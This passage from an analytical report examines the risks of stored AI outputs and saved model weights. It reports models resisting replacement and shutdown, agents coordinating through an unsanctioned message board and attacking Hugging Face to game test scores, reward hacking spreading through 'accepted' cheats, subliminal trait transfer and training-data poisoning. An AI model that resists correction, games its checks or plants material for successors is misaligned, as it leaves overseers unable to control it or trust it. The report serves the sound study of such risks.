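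If an AI stores a full report of a software flaw, maintainers can use it to fix the flaw, but until they do, an attacker can use it to break in. If the AI finds 100 flaws a week and maintainers fix 20, the number of reports that attackers can use grows by 80 a week, or more than 4,000 a year. If the AI found flaws twice as fast and repairs did not speed up, that number would grow by 180 a week.

Most of these flaws will probably never hurt anyone, because attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become known. But if that share stays the same as the number of known flaws grows, attacks will increase, and an attacker who stole the whole backlog could choose the worst flaws in it. If companies stopped searching, the flaws would remain, and other people's models could still find them. Companies could reduce the danger by having the AI propose a fix with each report, and by searching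 no faster than maintainers can test and install the fixes.

### Refusing a request and recalling a file

A company that runs an AI as a service can decide how to handle each request. It can refuse a suspicious question, record who asked it, close the user's account or withdraw the whole service. Ekins suggested controls of this kind for drug-design software. The company would check users' credentials, then give them access only through an interface that steers away from toxic molecules and limits how many molecules each person can generate.

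Once someone has copied a file, its owner can do none of this. The owner doesn't see who reads it and can't take it back, so any control has to come before the first copy leaves. After that, protection depends on what a reader still needs and on whether defenders can change the target:

| Stored result | What a user still needs | What defenders can do after it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Logjam table | A position between browser and server | Reject short primes |
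| List of toxic molecules | A laboratory, materials and skill | Restrict materials and equipment |
| Cryptographic weakness | Encrypted data and a working attack | Replace the cryptography, which leaves old recordings exposed |
| Report of a software flaw | A system without the fix | Install the fix |

For these results, a well-guarded running service can be safer than an archive, which reverses the usual comparison. People can also combine the two by keeping the file on a server that gives out one answer at a time, as Adrian and colleagues did with their own table. A user could still copy such a table row by row. If each account were limited to 100 requests a day, copying a million rows would take about 27 years with one account, but ten days with a thousand accounts.

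A running AI system can also help an attacker when the work goes wrong, which a stored file cannot do. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that in recent tests on biological threats, much of the information was already available, but AI models helped people solve practical problems and learn the unwritten skills that had held non-experts back. If someone fails to make a molecule from a stored list, a chatbot that doesn't refuse could suggest what to try next, while rereading the list would add nothing. A leaked list may therefore be less dangerous than an unguarded chatbot when the harm takes months of skilled laboratory work, but for a broken cipher or an unfixed flaw, the file may be the only thing an attacker lacked.

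## Whether a system that has been stopped is gone

Shutting down the system that produced an archive ends a process, but the system is gone only if no information remains that someone could use to restart it.

A process stops as soon as any one of the things it depends on fails. A running AI system needs power, working hardware and operators who are willing to leave it on. If each of these has an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, the system has only a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of running all year. A file needs only one surviving copy. If there are ten copies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of loss in a year, the chance that all ten vanish in that year is

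0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

That figure stays low over longer periods only if someone keeps replacing the lost copies. With yearly replacement, the chance of losing everything within a million years is about 1 in 10,000. Without replacement, there is a 95 per cent chance that all ten copies are gone after 50 years. A pattern can therefore far outlast the process that made it, but only if another process maintains it.

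The losses also have to be independent. One company may hold all ten copies and go bankrupt, or a faulty backup program may overwrite them all. If such an event has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it is ten million times as likely as ten separate losses.

Extra copies also make a system harder to get rid of. If people have a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each of ten copies, they have only a 35 per cent chance of deleting all ten.

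### Saved weights

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. On a disk they are static data, like a list of answers. When someone loads them onto suitable hardware, the system runs again with the same abilities and tendencies. "Stored" can therefore describe either a list of answers or a dormant agent.

Shutting down an agent halfway through a task erases the plan and recent observations in its working memory, unless someone has saved them. A system restarted from the weights alone has no record of the task. If the agent kept notes in files, however, the new process can read them and continue.

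A list of answers differs from a dormant agent in whether new inputs can produce new behaviour:

| Stored file | What it gives for an input that nobody considered |
|---|---|
| Printed plan or proof | Nothing, because it takes no inputs |
| Plain lookup table | Nothing, or a default action |
| Neural network that approximates a collision-avoidance table | A new choice from the same few instructions |
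| Route-finding program | A new route, on any map |
| Weights of a general-purpose language model | New text and plans, and new actions if someone connects it to tools |

A stored policy for running a business belongs near the bottom of this table because it has to be a program rather than a list.

Even if a model's weights, like any program that calculates its answers, count as a very compressed table, nobody can read the whole table. A model that takes in text as pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possible inputs of just three pieces, and a person checking one a second would need about four million years. People can read every answer in an archive before relying on it, but they can only sample what a saved model would do.

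Restarting a stopped model costs little compared with training it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, even a model that filled ten such servers would have cost about $100 an hour to run.

### Keeping a goal for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital storage could preserve the goals of an AI system or an institution for millions of years. Writing already preserves goals, but in little detail. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they had never heard of. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understands the institution's purposes and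 consult it about new cases. The mind might be an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, or a digital copy of a founder's brain.

The file must first survive without errors. The simplest kind of error correction keeps several copies of each bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value. Take a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, which comes to 2 terabytes. Suppose each stored bit has a daily chance of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping, which is roughly what ordinary computer memory might suffer, and a program repairs the file once a day. After a million years:

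| Copies of each bit | Expected number of wrong bits |
|---|---|
| 1 (no repair possible) | About 90 billion |
| 3 | About 4 |
| 5 | About 2 in 10 billion |

Five copies take up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, and more efficient codes need less space. But all of these methods assume that errors occur independently. That assumption would fail if, in Finnveden and colleagues' example, a meteor hit the computer and destroyed every bit at once. The institution would guard against such events by keeping copies far apart and replacing any it lost.

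A perfect file still doesn't guarantee that a running system keeps its goals. To act competently it has to learn about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, what it learns may change them even though the hardware never makes a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues propose to deal with this by restarting:

1. When a hard decision comes up, the institution loads a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift.
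2. It tells the copy only what it needs to know to judge the case.
3. It briefs other copies differently, for instance with the arguments in another order, and compares their judgments.
4. Copies that have learned less supervise the systems that do the daily work, and the institution resets those systems often.

If an argument kept making the copies disagree, the institution could avoid it. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, or technological progress altogether.

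Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the scheme to a world power that wants to fix a constitution permanently. An AI enforces the constitution, and officials reload the original version of the AI to check its successors. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

The scheme has demanding conditions. Someone must be able to give an AI the intended goals, though Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of that problem would be enough, because the AI doesn't have to be smarter than people. The institution must also have uncontested military and economic power, or its rivals could destroy the copies.

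Natural disasters also matter over such long periods. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that these disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation, or 63 per cent over a million years. They expect an institution run by machines to be much more likely to survive, because asteroids and volcanoes mainly threaten us by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and machines could use nuclear power.

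They consider the arguments about storage and military dominance solid, and are less sure of those about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by refusing to change at all. They claim only that this would be feasible and leave open how likely it is.

### Why immortality may not be enough

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book that makes a similar argument, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software is also immortal, but its values change too and it "consistently rots".

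Software rot is a good test of the argument because it affects files that don't change. An old program stops working when the machines and programs around it change, and people then have to edit or replace it. A dominant institution could prevent this by keeping the old machines too, but it would have to give up most further progress. The stored mind would be harder to handle, because a judge loaded after 10,000 years has to learn a great deal before it can understand the case, and that learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and say they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

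Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world while keeping its values stable. This is a strong reason not to expect the scenario, but it does little to refute the claim that a power with such control could preserve its goals for a very long time.

Forethought's essay answers a more general worry, that history has always been in flux. It compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that a period of change can end. To support the claim that the current one might, the essay argues that new technology could remove the causes of past change, such as rulers' deaths and their inability to choose their successors' values.

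The scheme matters for archives because it combines a stored pattern with running systems that protect it and act on it. Finnveden and colleagues mention the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names declaring that they would stand for ever. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Akhenaten had stored his goal in stone, but he left no one to keep enforcing it. A saved mind that nobody loads has no more power than the monuments did, but unlike them, it could resume pursuing the goal if someone loaded it a thousand years later.

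### What companies do with retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The cost of keeping models available to users grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, while storing their weights costs little. Companies therefore have a financial reason to stop running a model but hardly any to delete its weights.

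Anthropic gives several reasons for the promise, including researchers' interest in old models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cites safety, because some Claude models have resisted replacement in simulations like those mentioned earlier. The company hopes that models will resist retirement less if it is not final.

How far this helps depends on what a model cares about. Suppose one cares only about running again. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to resist shutdown succeeds, and *r* the chance that someone later restarts a retired model, whether or not it resisted. Then:

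gain from resisting = *s* × (1 − *r*)

If operators delete retired models, *r* is 0 and the gain is the full *s*. If they keep them all and restart half, the gain is half of *s*. But if they keep the files and never load them, *r* is still 0 and the promise changes nothing, except for a model that values the file itself. The promise also has no effect on a system like the van planner described earlier, which would resist being stopped because a stopped system can't lower costs.

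Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it and that other developers can request access. When staff interviewed the model about its retirement, it said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so they gave it a newsletter, which they review and post by hand. Anthropic does not promise the same for other models.

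In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects to how AI companies retire models. Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic says it relies partly on training models to view retirement more positively, so the change may simply mean that the training worked. What models say in interviews about retirement is weak evidence for either explanation because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the context can bias their answers.

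Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* points out that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if they are still too dangerous to release. The promise's long duration is a bigger problem for the archive proposal, because some versions depend on destroying the producer once it has finished. Anthropic has now ruled that out for any model it releases or uses widely, and its announcement makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

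A "retired" model can still be available, as GPT-4o shows. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users protested. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, but told customers in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that they could still use it through the API.

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the campaign to save GPT-4o. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded. Even if OpenAI said it had deleted the model, outsiders couldn't confirm this, because a company can't prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere. It can only prove that it still has the file, by loading it.

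Publishing a model's weights would remove the option of stopping it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A government can do this while one company hosts the model, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without access to its file. In distillation, they send a running model a huge number of questions and train another model on its replies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies say six AI firms based in China did this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Switching a model off ends this copying, but anyone who has already collected replies can still use them to train later systems.

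### Loss, theft and restart

A stored system can't act to prevent its own deletion as long as nobody loads the file, but people may still work to preserve it. GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning eight months after its removal from ChatGPT, many because of how it had talked to them. A system with the goal of surviving could try to win such supporters before its shutdown.

The other worries about persistence grow. A file can outlast any process, someone can steal it, and whoever has a copy of a saved model can restart it without the safeguards that its makers used. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing the file but increases the risk of theft. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of loss in a year and a 1 per cent chance of theft:

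| Copies | Chance that all are lost | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Keeping ten copies of a collection of proofs is better than keeping one, because theft does no harm. But for the weights of a system that might be dangerous, theft is worse than loss, because the owners can't undo it. If the owners need only the system's answers, keeping no copies of the weights is safest.

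Owners who want to study such a system later can encrypt every copy and divide the key among several people, so that nobody can restart it alone. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies useless, wherever they are, as long as nobody breaks the cipher. This doesn't affect a copy that someone took while the model was running, when the weights are usually unencrypted in the computer's memory.

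## What happens when other AI systems read or train on stored outputs

Even if the owners of an AI system destroy every copy of its weights, other AI systems may still read its stored outputs or train on them. Developers might train a new model on the archive, or a running agent might come across it while working or look up a result that the agent couldn't have produced itself. The owners can't know how capable a future reader will be.

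### Number lists that pass on a liking for wolves

In distillation, the model that writes the training data is the teacher and the model that trains on it is the student. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that appear to have nothing to do with them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with freely available models:

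1. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal, such as the wolf, and to think about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instructions, on those replies.
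5. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

A person reading the lists would have found no reference to wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. With its default instructions in place, the highest rate after training was 50.4 per cent.

The effect was also fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the default instructions before asking the questions, that student mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time. A liking for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

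Animal preferences are harmless, but other traits can pass between models in the same way. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) worry in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that a politically biased model could pass its bias to its successors through the code or mathematical reasoning it writes for their training, even if the bias appears nowhere in that text.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

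Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the proof uses a model that gives a single number as its output. Let **d** be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let **g** record how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about **g·d**. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by

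step = *r* × (**g·d**) × **g**

where *r* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by **d**:

step · **d** = *r* × (**g·d**)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the question was about.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, *a* and *b*, which start at 0. Each model's answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*, and the strength of its preference for wolves is *b*. If someone gives the teacher a preference for wolves by raising its *b* to 1, its answer about numbers also becomes 1. The student then trains on that answer. Training raises both of the student's weights equally, because both affect the answer equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student's preference for wolves is now half as strong as the teacher's, although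 it trained only on numbers.

In a different model, the liking for wolves might be *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at 0. A shared starting point helps because the numbers and the liking for wolves then depend on the same weights in the same way in both models.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the explanation to longer training, using a small experiment with handwritten digits.

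The proof also doesn't directly describe a teacher with ordinary weights that is instructed to love wolves. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns nearly the same vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its lists, nearly all the effect disappeared.

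### Whether the two models must start the same

Cloud and colleagues saw transfer between copies of one model but not between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models whose training history is public. They compared each student with control students that had trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and how much those students had gained:

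| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require the two models to share a starting point, but it is much stronger when they do. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports much weaker transfer across models.

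Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Shuffling an archive before training on it would therefore be an unreliable defence.

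A running teacher gave a stronger signal than stored outputs did. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. This needed less training, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A running teacher can supply the probability it assigned to every possible next word, while a stored list contains only the words it chose.

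Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their claim is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model. But the disagreement shows that the result depends heavily on the details of training, so it would be wrong to assume that every model trained on an archive inherits its producer's character.

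### Keeping hidden traits out of a new model

Developers can't rely on checking the answers. A theorem usually has many correct proofs, and a proof checker accepts any of them, so the choice among them could still carry a signal. Paraphrasing the training data is also unreliable. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that student models often acquired the trait anyway.

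A better defence was to penalise the student early in training for moving away from its original behaviour, then gradually remove the penalty. With number lists, this cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With worked mathematics solutions, the rise fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the student kept nearly all of its improvement at mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Applying the penalty only near the end of training worked less well.

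Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait hidden in a teacher model's outputs by training copies of one model on several different sets of those outputs. Each set teaches different skills, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. They isolate the most consistent change, exaggerate it to see what it does, and then subtract it. In their tests, this recovered animal preferences without anyone naming them in advance. But the method always produces some direction of change, so people still have to judge whether it reflects a harmful trait or an ordinary skill.

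Developers who don't need the archive as training data can avoid the problem by not training on it. If they do need it, training another copy of the producer's starting model is the riskiest choice, and training a model with a different origin is safer.

### A few planted documents

Someone can also put harmful training material into an archive on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included harmful documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally.

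At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, though 100 were not. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

A larger archive therefore doesn't reduce the danger from planted documents, and it makes them harder to find. Random checks would probably miss them. If 250 of 10 million documents are planted, checking 1,000 at random gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one.

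Gibberish is easy to teach and notice, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could give a large model a complicated hidden goal. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened another planted behaviour, in which a model switched from English to German.

Archive owners can make it harder to plant documents by recording where each one came from and excluding any with no known source. This works against outsiders, but it would not stop an AI system that produced the archived outputs and had a motive to influence its successors, because the records would correctly list that system as the source. In that case, developers would have to train only on short answers that leave the system little choice in what to write, or use none of its work.

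### The message board of July 2026

Stored text that an agent reads during a task can change what it does next, even if the agent was never trained on that text. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

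Investigators at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents unsolvable tasks, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

Part of the effect came from saved text. An agent's messages stayed on the board even if a technical reset wiped its recent memory. Agents that OpenAI launched two or three days after the board began could read messages from earlier ones. In this way the board served as an unplanned archive.

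The agents also communicated live, asking each other questions, dividing up work and arguing over it. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that one agent.

On 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main attack coordinators METR had identified. Their messages remained, but activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This suggests that the attack depended heavily on running agents, though METR also links the fall to a lack of useful results, which weakens the evidence. The period METR studied ended on 13 July, and OpenAI has reported that agents broke into more of its systems after that.

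Erasing shared storage between runs would stop messages from reaching agents that start later. Agents running at the same time could still exchange messages, so operators also have to keep agents from writing where others can read.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

The July incident mixed saved messages and live conversation, so it can't show what either would have done alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

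When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that listed its teammates' code and labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the file, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In some experiments the entries came from teammates that were still working. In most, Vaid planted a cheat, often one that an agent had written in an earlier experiment. The planted entries spread cheating just as effectively, with 96 per cent of agents cheating in one case, so a saved file was enough without an active teammate.

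The "accepted" label had a strong effect. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent with one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that correct code fails.

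Saved text was much less effective at spreading a general habit of cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem and stayed in the same conversation cheated on the next in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

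Networks of 256 agents showed a similar pattern. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Models also behaved very differently, so the danger of a stored file can depend on which model reads it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

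Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Archive owners could also keep rejected work away from agents, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops cheats from spreading.

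### Personas that return from saved prompts

Saved text can also recreate a chatbot's way of talking. In 2025 some users reported that they could bring back a persona they had grown attached to by pasting its saved description into a new conversation. The evidence is mainly their own accounts and the conversations they chose to share. A fair test would give the same model different descriptions and ask judges to pick out the original persona without knowing which description was used.

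Even a successful test wouldn't show that the persona had existed between the old conversations and the new one. A model can take on a character from a short description, as the teacher models in the wolf experiment did from a few sentences, so a running model can produce similar behaviour again from the saved description. People who saved the description may also remember the old conversations and steer the new one towards them.

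The evidence is better for ideas that spread among agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent received a goal or ideology in its instructions and persuaded others to adopt it through ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, where it survived a reset that cleared their conversations. It did not spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

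To end a persona or an unwanted goal, an operator therefore has to clear the agent's notes as well as its conversation. A warning also helps, but only if it is in place before the agent reads the text.

### Plans waiting for an agent

A stored output can also help a later agent just by being correct. If question-answering systems have already written good plans and forecasts, a new agent could use them at once. It might then skip the early period of bad planning that people who worried about AI agents often expected, which would have given everyone time to learn from small failures. This is sometimes called a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers already exist when someone writes the software that can make full use of them.

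Suppose a harmful project has ten hard steps, and an agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of working out each one. Its chance of completing all ten is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

Suppose an agent must solve ten problems to complete a dangerous task, and has an independent 1 in 2 chance of solving each. Its chance of solving all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If it can read an archive that already contains correct answers to eight of them, only two are left and its chance rises to 1 in 4. The agent is no more intelligent than before, so testing it without the archive would not reveal the added danger.

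Some people have concluded that work on improving tools could also make future agents more dangerous. More surprisingly, some have concluded that developers should build agents sooner, before the stock of plans grows. That would bring the main danger closer in order to reduce something that makes it worse. People could instead reduce the risk from stored plans directly, by storing fewer of them or limiting access to them.

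Developers now build agents from the same models that answer questions, so an agent can often write the plan itself. This also weakens the argument's starting assumption that planning tools would become very good while agents stayed weak. An archive is most useful to an agent when it holds something the agent couldn't easily reproduce, such as the result of a very long computation, measurements from real experiments, or answers from a stronger, unreleased model.

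Since plans that depend on outwitting people soon go out of date, the overhang is likely to be largest for designs and discoveries.

Owners of stored outputs can limit the risk from other AI systems by keeping the outputs on computers that agents can't reach, or by having a person approve each request. They can also avoid asking for complete plans when they need only one part. None of this helps after publication, because agents can then find the material online and developers may include it in training data.

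### A letter to future AI

Some people have written texts for future AI systems, hoping to make them safer. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses an AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Turchin assumes that such a system will read everything people have written about AI, warns that much of this literature could look like instructions for taking over the world, and offers about 40 arguments for sparing humanity.

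Many of the arguments have the same form. An AI with almost any goal could look after people with one millionth of its resources, and it would gain by doing so if this raised its chance of survival by more than one in a million. Turchin suggests several reasons why looking after people might help the AI survive. For example, people could be useful to it, or it might be in a simulation that tests how it treats them.

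Others had tried something similar. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't in one of those simulations. The artist George Widener makes complicated pictures out of digits, hoping that a future AI will enjoy solving them and want to keep people alive.

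One objection is that equally speculative arguments might favour killing everyone, which would cancel out the arguments for sparing people. Turchin replies that the two sides don't balance, because extinction can't be undone, whereas an AI that spares people can still change its mind. This reply is weakest when people might switch the AI off. If they had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the AI could lose far more by waiting than the one-in-a-million gain it was offered.

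Turchin's estimate that publishing the text improves humanity's chance of survival by around 1 per cent is a guess. Better evidence supports the premise that writing about AI affects how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while those about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

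That result supports Turchin's worry about the existing literature more than it supports the letter. Tice and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by training them on additional documents, whereas the letter is a single text that has to persuade a capable reader. The result also gives archive owners a reason to check how their files portray AI before anyone trains on them.

Turchin recognises that hackers could also use plain text to influence a future AI. Developers can defend against this by training models to treat what they read as evidence about its author rather than as something to obey, as Bengio and colleagues propose for their predictor. Hostile messages would be less able to control a model trained this way, but the model would also have less reason to follow the advice in Turchin's message.
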